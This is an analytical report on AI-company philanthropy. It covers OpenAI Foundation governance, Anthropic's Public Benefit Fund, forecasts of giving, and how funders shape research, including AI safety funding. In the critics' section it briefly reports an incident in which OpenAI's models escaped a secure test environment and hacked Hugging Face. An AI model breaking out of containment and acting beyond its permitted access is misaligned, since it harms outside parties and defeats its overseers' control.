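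- The company must give the foundation the staff, AI models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, a weakening of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

The notice period gives the attorney general three weeks to study a deal and, if necessary, ask a San Francisco court to stop it, but it does not give the attorney general a veto.

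These safeguards depend on a foundation board that is nearly the same as the company's, with nine of its 11 members sitting on both. These nine owe their loyalty to the mission as foundation directors, but as company directors they must also consider investors' interests, except on safety. The memorandum's remedy is yearly training in both sets of duties.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only foundation director not on the company's board until Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on September 9, 2026. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government. He joined seven weeks before the deadline for having a second director who was not on the company's board. The memorandum's term "current" director could mean someone already on the board when OpenAI signed, but even the foundation's critics accept that his appointment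 meets the condition.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

More than 60 organisations have joined EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, unions and civil rights groups, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They mainly object that the people who should restrain the company also run it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control without honouring their purpose. It notes that two finance executives joined both boards in July 2026.

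The review also lists directors' personal interests. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The foundation therefore needs directors with no stake in the other company to check such deals, although these interests do not prove that any deal was bad for the foundation.

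The critics' best evidence on safety is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI had recently dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks. California is investigating. There appears to be no public record of the safety committee halting a release.

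Some of the criticism is overstated. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the memorandum requires the foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the memorandum only gives the committee powers and sets no staffing level. The review also says OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement. The memorandum left the mission in the nonprofit's legal charter unchanged, so the change of wording elsewhere is more symbolic than legal.

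OpenAI answers that the company and the foundation have the same mission, so serving one serves the other. Taylor argues that the restructuring keeps the nonprofit in charge and gives it a direct path to large resources before the most powerful AI arrives. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) rejected an earlier petition from critics and wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not object to the restructuring. He said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose.

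The argument from resources is strong. The nonprofit went from $14 million to $167 billion, a sum it could hardly have raised from donors. The argument from a shared mission is weaker, because the memorandum would not need to bar directors from considering shareholders' financial interests if those interests never conflicted with the mission. The agreement may also change. In June 2026, Fortune quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen it before going public.

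### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on October 18, 2026, a month before its stock market debut. The company contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its total shares when options and other shares it expects to issue are counted. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. By December 4 the stock was about 45% above that price, Fortune reported, which puts the fund at roughly $102 billion. The fund is separate from the cofounders' pledges and the staff match.

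The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. The early December price was about 3% below that.

Anthropic has not yet explained how it will count later steps. At a share price of $830, ten times the baseline, the stock would have passed 18 steps if each is 50% of the original baseline, or $41.50, and the board could raise the fund's share from 5% to 41%. If each step is instead 50% above the one before, the stock would have passed five, and the board could raise the share to 15%. The increases are at the board's discretion, so it may also add nothing.

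Possible uses include large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose income because of AI. Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. Tax is another reason to choose one. A company can deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, so donating $70 billion at once would almost certainly waste most of the deduction.

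Anthropic says that none of the fund's Anthropic equity will go to lobbying or political giving in any country. The company can still make political gifts from its other money. If the fund took over charitable projects that Anthropic would otherwise have paid for, such as its $200 million programme on AI and jobs, the company would have more money for other uses, including politics.

Anthropic has promised more detail on the fund's governance in the coming months. It has not announced who will choose the grants, when they will be paid or who will receive them. For now, its board has the final say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven members, and the cofounders decide the other three through their special share, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

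### Has Anthropic given the shares away?

Like a founder who moves shares into a philanthropic LLC, Anthropic has not yet given anything away, and no outside charity has a claim on the shares. Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) cautioned that the plan may be less generous than it appears.

Anthropic disclosed the plan in its stock market filing, so investors bought their shares knowing that the fund's 846.8 million shares might one day go to good causes. Taking them back later would embarrass the company. But a company can issue new stock to a charity whenever its board decides to, so setting aside shares in a subsidiary adds little to Anthropic's ability to give. The fund is best understood as a corporate wealth pledge backed by a specific block of shares.

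Anthropic could complete the gift by transferring the shares to a charity or trust it does not own. As a weaker step, it could keep the shares in the fund but sign a binding contract to send them to named charities if it closes the fund or misses a deadline. Independent directors would help choose grants, but appointing them would not complete the gift if Anthropic could dismiss them and take the shares back.

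Outsiders can watch for a transfer in the company's accounts. A US company that gives its own stock to an independent charity generally records the value as an expense, but when it moves stock to a subsidiary, the two entries cancel out. Transferring the whole block to an independent charity at the early December price would produce an expense of about $102 billion.

### Older foundations that own companies

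Charities have controlled large companies for a long time, especially in northern Europe. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and holds about 77% of its votes. Under its charter, the foundation must provide a stable base for the company and support science and humanitarian work, and it cannot sell its high-vote shares. In America, Milton Hershey left his chocolate company to a trust for a school for poor children. The trust still holds about 80% of the votes.

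| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's fund | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | About 26%, plus rights to more | 5%, counting shares still to be issued | About 28% | More than a quarter |
| Power over the company's board | Appoints every director | None | About 77% of votes | About 80% of votes |
| Main source of cash for giving | Share sales | Share sales | Dividends and other investments | Dividends and other investments |

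Novo Nordisk pays large dividends, so its foundation can grant more than $1 billion a year without selling its stake. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on computing and are not known to pay dividends, so the charitable funds tied to them will have to sell shares to give much away.

Research on companies owned by foundations is fairly encouraging. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that such companies in Denmark borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that they do better when the foundation's board keeps its distance from the company's managers. OpenAI has close to the opposite arrangement, with nine directors shared between the foundation and the company. Hansmann and Thomsen's finding is a correlation among mostly mature businesses,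 so it may not apply to a young company growing as fast as OpenAI.

A foundation can also use its votes to replace a company's board members abruptly. After Novo Nordisk's shares fell sharply, its foundation pushed out the company's chair and independent directors in late 2025 and put its own chair, a former chief executive of the company, in charge of the board. The foundation acted mainly to rescue the business. Cases in which a foundation knowingly made its company poorer to serve its charitable purpose are harder to find.

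A charity that tries to reduce its dependence on one company can be blocked, as the Hershey trust was. In July 2002 its trustees announced that they wanted to sell control of the company and diversify, since the school depended on one stock. The shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the town and its jobs. The trustees gave up and the price fell to $65. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that blocking the sale cost the trust roughly $850 million.

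The official who enforces a charity's purpose may therefore have other aims. California's agreement with OpenAI mentions jobs and tax revenue in its opening pages, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state. If the foundation decided that its mission required shrinking or selling the company, California would have economic reasons to resist.

### When the mission lowers the share price

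Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model. It falls within the company's risk thresholds, but the foundation's safety committee thinks it could help someone make a biological weapon and wants six more months of work. If OpenAI waited, rivals would release their models first, and investors would value the company 10% lower.

At the end-of-2025 valuation, other shareholders would lose about $40 billion and the foundation about $14 billion. The foundation's loss would be more than half of the $25 billion it has promised to give and about 340 times what it granted in 2025.

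Under the memorandum, only the mission counts in safety decisions, but the foundation's money also serves the mission. A director could argue in good faith that losing $14 billion for curing diseases harms humanity too. At $5,000 for each life saved, roughly the estimate for the most effective health charities, $14 billion would save 2.8 million people. A director who reasoned this way would support the delay only if they expected it to prevent more deaths than that. No health charity could spend so much at that price, so the true figure is lower, but the argument would still favour release.

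The memorandum, however, forbids the company's board to consider stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and the foundation is a stockholder. On that reading, directors must ignore the $14 billion. But they would have to do so when their choice could halve the foundation's plans, and most of them would also have to deal with the company's other investors afterward.

The foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the board, because its control comes from Class N. Bracy and Aguilar present this as a risk that investors should know about, since the company would answer to an owner with nothing to lose from a lower share price. For the mission, that would be an advantage. A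 foundation that had sold half its stake would lose $7 billion from the delay instead of $14 billion, and would have cash to give away. It would, however, give up any future growth in the value of the shares it sold.

Anthropic's board would face the same decision, and it must weigh investors' money along with the public benefit. A 10% fall from the early December price would cost the fund about $10 billion. It would also move the stock further below $124.50, the price at which the board may add another 2%, or about $42 billion in shares. So even directors who cared only about good causes would have a reason to release the model on time. Anthropic could remove part of that incentive by adding shares on fixed dates, whatever the price.

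## How much AI money is likely to be given, and when

Four pools of AI company shares, worth about $580 billion in early December 2026, could go to charity. Far less than that will reach charities in any one year. The estimate below is an illustration based on round assumptions, which readers can replace with their own.

### The four pools

| Pool | Holding | Value | Earliest date for large sums |
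|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cofounders' pledges | 1.35bn shares | $162bn | Spring 2027, with the rest free by November 18, 2027 |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | 800m shares | $96bn | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8m shares | $102bn | No date announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI | $220bn | Already making grants, but must sell shares to give much more |
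| Total | | $580bn | |

The Anthropic values assume $120 a share. On December 4 the stock reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44, down 5.45% on the day, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), implying a previous close of about $121. The staff holding combines roughly 240 million pledged shares with 560 million matching shares, both calculated from TechCrunch's estimates.

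OpenAI has no market price, so the table values its foundation's 26% stake at about $220 billion. This assumes the company is worth $850 billion, the valuation Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, used in May in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). The $220 billion excludes the foundation's rights to further shares. The table also leaves out Elon Musk's and Sam Altman's pledges because neither man has set a date or named a fixed block of shares.

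For scale, the 50 largest private foundations in America together hold more than $535 billion, according to Arcot (2026), in *Philanthropy's best kept secret*.

### Assumptions and where they come from

Each pool's yearly grants come from one multiplication:

yearly grants = value × part finally given × part in hand × payout

The "part in hand" is the share of the eventual gift that has reached a body ready to grant it. The annual payout is a percentage of all the money handed over so far, not of what remains. If the unspent money earns 6% a year, a 10% payout can last about 16 years and a 15% payout about nine.

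| Pool | Part finally given (low / middle / high) | Part in hand (2027 / 2030 / 2035) | Payout (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofounders | 25% / 50% / 85% | 10% / 40% / 90% | 5% / 10% / 15% |
| Staff and match | 60% / 85% / 100% | 25% / 100% / 100% | 5% / 12% / 15% |
| Public Benefit Fund | 10% / 50% / 100% | 10% / 40% / 90% | 5% / 10% / 15% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 11% / 50% / 100% | 25% / 50% / 100% | 5% / 10% / 15% |

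The range for the cofounders comes from the Giving Pledge. Its original signers have given about 18% of their wealth, or 36% of the half they promised. Without the pledge's own founders, the share of the promise given is 24%, close to the low assumption. The high assumption is based on signers who have died, who gave an average of 43% of their wealth, or 86% of the promise. The middle assumption is above 36% because the Anthropic pledge is counted in shares, which makes it easier to keep in a rising market.

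These rates may not carry over to seven younger people who promised a larger share and made their pledge public only in January 2026. They expect AI to change the world soon, which could make them give faster. They also work together, so their decisions are not independent. If one gives early or backs out, the others may be more likely to do the same. The share of the promised money they give could well be close to 0% or 100%, and an estimate of 50% would only be the average of those two outcomes.

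The estimate has them handing over a tenth of their eventual gift each year from 2027, partly because spreading gifts out saves tax.

No earlier matching programme gives a usable rate for staff. The assumed rates are high because many employees have already moved shares irrevocably into donor-advised funds. In two cases they are below 100% because some staff may leave before their shares vest. The 2027 estimate counts half the money for half the year.

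The range for the Public Benefit Fund is little more than a guess, since Anthropic still owns the shares and has no track record with a fund like this. For the OpenAI Foundation, the low case is roughly the $25 billion it has promised. In the middle case, it grants $11 billion a year by 2035, or 5% of its present stake, which is what it would have to pay out as a private foundation. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said in a July 2026 debate with Rob Reich that he suspects it will eventually become one (*What should we do about all this AI money?*, Asterisk).

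The low payout rate of 5% is the legal minimum for private foundations. It isn't especially pessimistic for very large ones, because 17 of the 40 largest averaged less than 5% over five years, according to FoundationMark research cited by Arcot. The middle rate of 10% is close to the Gates Foundation's 9.5%, and the high rate is slightly above the rate under a plan to close in ten years.

The payout rate assumed for staff is 12%, half the national rate for donor-advised funds. Reich expects many staff to leave money in their accounts because they are young and have full-time jobs. Berger is less worried because donor-advised funds have a high average payout, though that average includes some accounts that make no grants.

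### From $580 billion to $21 billion a year

The middle case works out as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Pool | Finally given | Yearly grants once all is in hand | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cofounders | 162 × 50% = 81 | 81 × 10% = 8.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Staff and match | 96 × 85% = 82 | 82 × 12% = 9.8 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 102 × 50% = 51 | 51 × 10% = 5.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
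| OpenAI Foundation | 220 × 50% = 110 | 110 × 10% = 11.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| Total (before rounding) | 324 | 34.0 | 6.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 |

The same steps with the other assumptions give the low and high cases:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total finally given | $133bn | $324bn | $556bn |
| Grants in 2027 | $1.3bn | $6.5bn | $15bn |
| Grants in 2030 | $4.5bn | $21bn | $45bn |
| Grants in 2035 | $6.4bn | $33bn | $80bn |

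Giving is unlikely to surge in the first year. In the middle case, grants from all four pools in 2027 total less than MacKenzie Scott gave away in 2025. The high figure for 2027 is hard to believe because more than half of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which would have to increase its payouts from several hundred million dollars in 2026 to more than $8 billion in 2027.

Staff hold a sixth of the value but supply nearly half of the grants in 2030. If none of the seven cofounders gave anything before 2031, the 2030 total would fall only from $20.6 billion to $17.3 billion. Their decisions affect giving much more in 2035 and later.

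### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Range tested | Total finally given | Grants in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices of both companies | 60% fall to doubling | $129bn–$647bn | $8bn–$41bn |
| Part finally given | Low to high | $133bn–$556bn | $10bn–$32bn |
| Payout | Low to high | No change | $9bn–$28bn |

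Share prices matter most because they could plausibly move the furthest. The formula multiplies its three inputs, so a 10% change in any of them changes the 2030 figure by 10%. The Packard Foundation suffered a fall of close to 60% after 1999, and Ransohoff uses a doubling in her higher scenario.

Anthropic's first weeks on the market show how much its share price affects the middle case for 2030. The stock touched $73.85 in late November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that price the middle case would be $14.8 billion, and at the December 4 high it would be $21.1 billion, with OpenAI's value unchanged.

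The giving could itself lower the share price, because charities would have to sell most of the shares they received. The three Anthropic pools contain about 3 billion shares, more than two and a half times as many as the company sold in its debut. But a doubling of the price might also add more than the table shows, because Anthropic's board can enlarge the Public Benefit Fund as the company's value rises. The reported share price for the first increase is $124.50, 33 cents above the December 4 high.

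In 2030, charities would receive under $2 billion in the low case if prices also fell by 60%, and about $91 billion in the high case if prices doubled.

### Why published forecasts differ

TechCrunch's $156 billion is a stock of assets, so it can't be compared directly with yearly grants. It also leaves out the cofounders and OpenAI. The two pools it counts, the staff's shares and the Public Benefit Fund, are worth $198 billion at $120 a share. In the middle case, charities would eventually receive $133 billion of that. Canelakes noted that at the November 23 price the total equalled nearly a quarter of a year's American giving. Paid out at 10% a year, it would add a little over 2% to annual American giving.

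The most influential forecast of yearly giving is Ransohoff's $37 billion. She counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's cofounders and $60 billion for its employees, then assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of the $370 billion total each year. She estimated that the yearly figure would be closer to $100 billion if both companies doubled in value and donors aimed to spend 15%.

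Ransohoff's asset total is smaller than the $580 billion above because she wrote before Anthropic announced its fund and went public. Her yearly figure is still higher than the middle case for 2030. With December's values, her method gives $58 billion a year. Allowing for broken promises and the staff's slightly faster payout lowers that to $34 billion, and allowing for money that donors haven't yet handed over lowers it to $21 billion. These reductions don't necessarily contradict Ransohoff, who calls her figure intended spending and accepts that actual spending could be much lower.

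Many later forecasts start from hers, so their agreement adds little evidence. TNW pointed out that Berger's estimate of about $40 billion a year is essentially the same model restated by its largest expected beneficiary. *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (Vota, 2026) applies the 5% minimum payout for foundations to similar pools and gets about $17 billion. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls $50 billion "fairly conservative", although that is well above Ransohoff's central figure. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research group, gives $50 billion to $100 billion a year over the next few years. At December's prices, even the high case would not reach $50 billion a year by 2030.

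One forum model, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), starts with the same $370 billion but reduces it based on how much donors can sell, how fast they pay out and which causes they choose. It covers only money for AI safety, so its estimates should be much lower than forecasts of all giving.

Past giving by the wealthy supports the sceptics. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the excitement about AI money with earlier hopes for the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds, and predicts that the new money will change less than people think. Reich told Asterisk that wealthy people have tended to give 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, which would be $6 billion to $9 billion a year on $580 billion. That rate is probably too low for these pools, because it describes giving from private wealth and some of this money already belongs to charities.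 Reich also thinks the forecasts could be too low, because donors who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years have a reason to spend before then.

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025. The middle case equals about 1% of that total in 2027, 3% in 2030 and 5% in 2035, though some of the money will go abroad. According to *Philanthropy 50* (Di Mento, 2026), America's biggest donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, which is close to the middle case's figure for 2030.

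### Could charities use the money?

American charities as a whole could probably absorb $21 billion a year. Ransohoff thinks a sector that already handles $600 billion could take another $50 billion "without much trouble". An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the country's 1.8 million nonprofits can use the new wealth without a whole new infrastructure, and that technology workers are wrong to believe nonprofits lack talent and speed.

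The harder problem is finding enough work that these donors want to fund. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". By Ransohoff's figures, $50 billion a year would pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Spending the middle-case amount for 2030 would still take about 40 GiveWells or 2,000 such institutes.

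Grantmakers' staffing gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to grant $21 billion. Coefficient Giving has about 180 staff and grants roughly $1 billion a year, or $5.6 million per person. The Gates Foundation spends about $3.8 million per person. At those rates, granting $21 billion would take 3,700 to 5,400 people. The OpenAI Foundation's share alone would take at least 1,000, and OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee in 2024. Berger told Asterisk that Coefficient is trying to spend faster and build capacity to serve other donors, but he expects well under half of the new money to follow its advice.

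Donors can manage with fewer staff if they accept less control, as Scott does. Reich thinks rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid a large staff, but can usually have only two of the three. He suggests giving through organisations like Coefficient, which also funds Asterisk.

Some existing programs could also use very large sums. Berger compared $40 billion a year with the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, which were about that size, so giving in the middle case for 2030 could replace roughly half of the lost aid. CGD's proposals include malaria nets, treatment for severely malnourished children and wider vaccination. Reich recommends GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, as a default for donors who can't decide. He also thinks universities could absorb $1 billion fairly quickly, but Asterisk's editor, Clara Collier, objected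 that student numbers are falling and that small experimental colleges are already struggling.

An organisation is most likely to receive more money than it can spend well when many donors favour it. If Anthropic's staff sent half of their 2030 grants to GiveWell, GiveWell would receive $4.9 billion, about ten times its current annual budget. It would then have to fund programmes that do less good per dollar, or hold the money until it found better ones.

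## How donors change what researchers study

Some of the AI money will pay for research, including research on the companies it came from. A big funder can change what a field studies without telling anyone what to conclude. It can pay for research jobs and training, choose the questions, and set up the journals and meetings where researchers become known. It can also make researchers reluctant to publish anything that might cost them their next grant.

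### How funding steers a field

In 1984 the Rockefeller Foundation began a programme on rice biotechnology. Rice fed much of the world, but plant biologists knew far less about it than about other staple crops, and nobody had mapped its DNA. The foundation gave grants to strong laboratories and persuaded some reluctant ones to work on rice. It also paid for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, so young scientists built their careers on the crop. International meetings and a new journal, the *Rice Biotechnology Quarterly*, kept researchers in touch. More than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part by 2000. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's records, rice went from a marginal subject to the cornerstone of plant molecular biology in 17 years.

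A donor's influence can outlast the grants. A fellow who trained in rice research may become a professor, hire students to work on rice and review other people's grant applications. Money given to a new field can therefore have more influence than the same sum given to an established one, where other funders supported most reviewers' careers.

It is harder to document what researchers avoid studying, because a study that nobody proposes leaves no record. Even without a threat from the funder, a laboratory director with ten salaries to pay can guess which results would make a grant renewal less likely.

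In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly supports work on the dangers of AI, withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing". Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, also reports that the organisation running SFF's grant rounds does not want to recommend work that would coarsen public discussion of AI. There may be good reasons for both decisions, but applicants now know that they can lose funding over what they say in public.

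### Rockefeller and molecular biology

For most of the 1920s, Rockefeller's charities gave universities buildings and endowments and let them decide what to study. One of them granted $16 million for the natural sciences from 1923 to 1929, and only 1.6% of it went directly to research. A reorganisation in 1928 gave the Rockefeller Foundation's officers much more say. In 1932 Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist, took charge of its natural sciences division. He wanted biologists to use the tools of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology" for the work he was funding.

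In *The Management of Science*, Kohler uses the foundation's archives to describe how Weaver worked. Weaver preferred to give grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, each tied to a specific project. He sought out applicants, chose the projects and often discreetly influenced their design. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven on hormones and nutrition, and six in genetics. One grant helped a group at Columbia University use heavy water in biological experiments, and another helped The Svedberg, a Swedish chemist, develop the ultracentrifuge, which separates molecules by spinning them very fast.

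Other subjects lost money at the same time. Weaver's first plan had also covered earth science, psychology and probability theory, but the foundation's president cut most of it and the trustees ended the earth science grants in 1934. The foundation also abolished the research grants that universities had spent as they liked, and reduced fellowships in mathematics and the physical sciences.

Raymond Fosdick, a trustee who later became the foundation's president, warned in 1934 that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, also warned that Weaver's plan would tempt scientists to choose subjects for the grants.

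Historians still debate whether this money created molecular biology or followed it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* claims that the foundation "almost singlehandedly" rooted the new science. The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view in 1982. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am accepts that Rockefeller sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, but argues that this did little to build molecular biology as a discipline, which emerged only in the 1960s.

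Four historians published replies. One, Edward Yoxen, argued that by selecting problems, experimental systems and methods, the foundation changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, also argues that the field did not develop at random. García Deister suspects that such accounts rely on hindsight. Historians treat the 1961 model of how bacteria switch genes on and off as the answer to a problem Rockefeller had identified decades earlier, which makes the foundation look more central than it was.

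Geneticists, embryologists and chemists had been promoting versions of Weaver's idea throughout the 1920s. He added money for new instruments and for projects that crossed departments. Based on Kohler's evidence, molecular biology would probably have appeared without Weaver, though perhaps later and in different laboratories. By the 1950s government and industry were funding the field on a larger scale, and Rockefeller moved on to agriculture.

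### Two weeks of economics for judges

The Olin Foundation, which closed in 2005, helped spread law and economics, a school of thought that judges legal rules by their costs and benefits. According to Tech Deeps' *Manne seminars* (2019), Olin was among the backers of the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which the law professor Henry Manne launched in 1976. Corporations paid too. Manne recalled writing to 11 large companies, stressing antitrust law, and getting $10,000 from each.

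The institute invited judges to a two-week course at a beachside hotel, paid their expenses and let them bring their families. The lecturers included economists with different politics, such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, although one regular instructor recalled that Manne kept the liberals to less contentious topics. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) measures the course's effect on judges' decisions. The study covers only judges who attended at some point, because those who applied may already have favoured free markets more than those who didn't. It compares the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign cases roughly at random, so colleagues should get similar ones. The exact year of attendance was partly a matter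 of luck, because the course was often full and took judges in order of application.

The data cover about 200,000 appeal cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Votes may have been shifting already |
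| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 points | No clear rise for drug crimes |
| Length of sentences | Up 19.6% | Depends more on the statistical method |
| Votes in antitrust cases | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |

The result on agencies matters most for regulation, but it is fragile. In some versions of the analysis, voting patterns were already changing in the three years before attendance, so some judges may have signed up because their views were changing. The effect also disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each year a judge served. An earlier draft reported more lenient antitrust rulings, but the final version treats that evidence as mixed.

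Some details fit the idea that judges learned from their teachers. Friedman wanted to legalise drugs, and sentences for drug crimes rose the least. The judges also used more economic concepts in their opinions but no more statistical language, so they seem to have picked up a way of thinking rather than a technical skill.

The course can explain only part of the courts' move to the right. Ash and colleagues use their lowest estimate for economic cases, which is that the share of conservative votes rose by 5 percentage points among judges who attended. Since 40% of judges attended, that adds 2 points across the courts, a tenth of the 20-point rise between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

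The study doesn't separate the effect of Olin's money from that of other donors' money, and it looked at judges rather than researchers. But it is unusually good evidence that training can change what professionals decide, even when nobody pays them to decide a particular way.

### Company money and medical trials

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether a funder's interests affect findings, because most clinical trials name their sponsors and many are similar enough to compare. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

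| What favoured the sponsor's product | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether it works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to use because its confidence interval runs from a large fall to a near tripling. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results.

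The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A company could still favour its drug by testing it against a weak rival or by not publishing disappointing trials. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they expect a product to work, which would make their results more favourable without any manipulation. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings, but its comparison can't fully rule out this explanation.

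More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The most cited trials are not a typical sample, because trials of successful new drugs attract more citations than trials of failed ones.

### Who pays for AI safety research

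AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Manifund's November 2026 estimates cover the main outside funders but leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
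| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund | Not published | $100m |
| SFF | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1.85bn |

Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total and expects to supply 54% of the 2026 total. The three largest funders' share falls from 89% to 78%. These percentages are rough because Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and because some money that one funder gave to another is counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience by November 1.

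The funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, is providing the rest. Both men are backing Lightcone Commons, one of the seven smaller funders.

Anthropic's staff could soon change these proportions. In the middle-case forecast, they would grant $9.8 billion in 2030. A tenth of that, if it went to AI safety, would roughly equal Coefficient's entire 2026 budget for catastrophic risks.

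### What the grants favour

Public grant data rarely show which research questions received money. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that 86% of that round went to AI and 7% to biological risks, but it doesn't break down the AI grants by topic.

In 2024 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, made $28 million of recorded grants for technical safety research. According to a LessWrong forum post quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, 68% of that money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. These measurements are useful to companies and governments, but less than a third of the money was left for every other technical approach, including ways of making the models safer. Coefficient has grown so much since then that the proportions may have changed.

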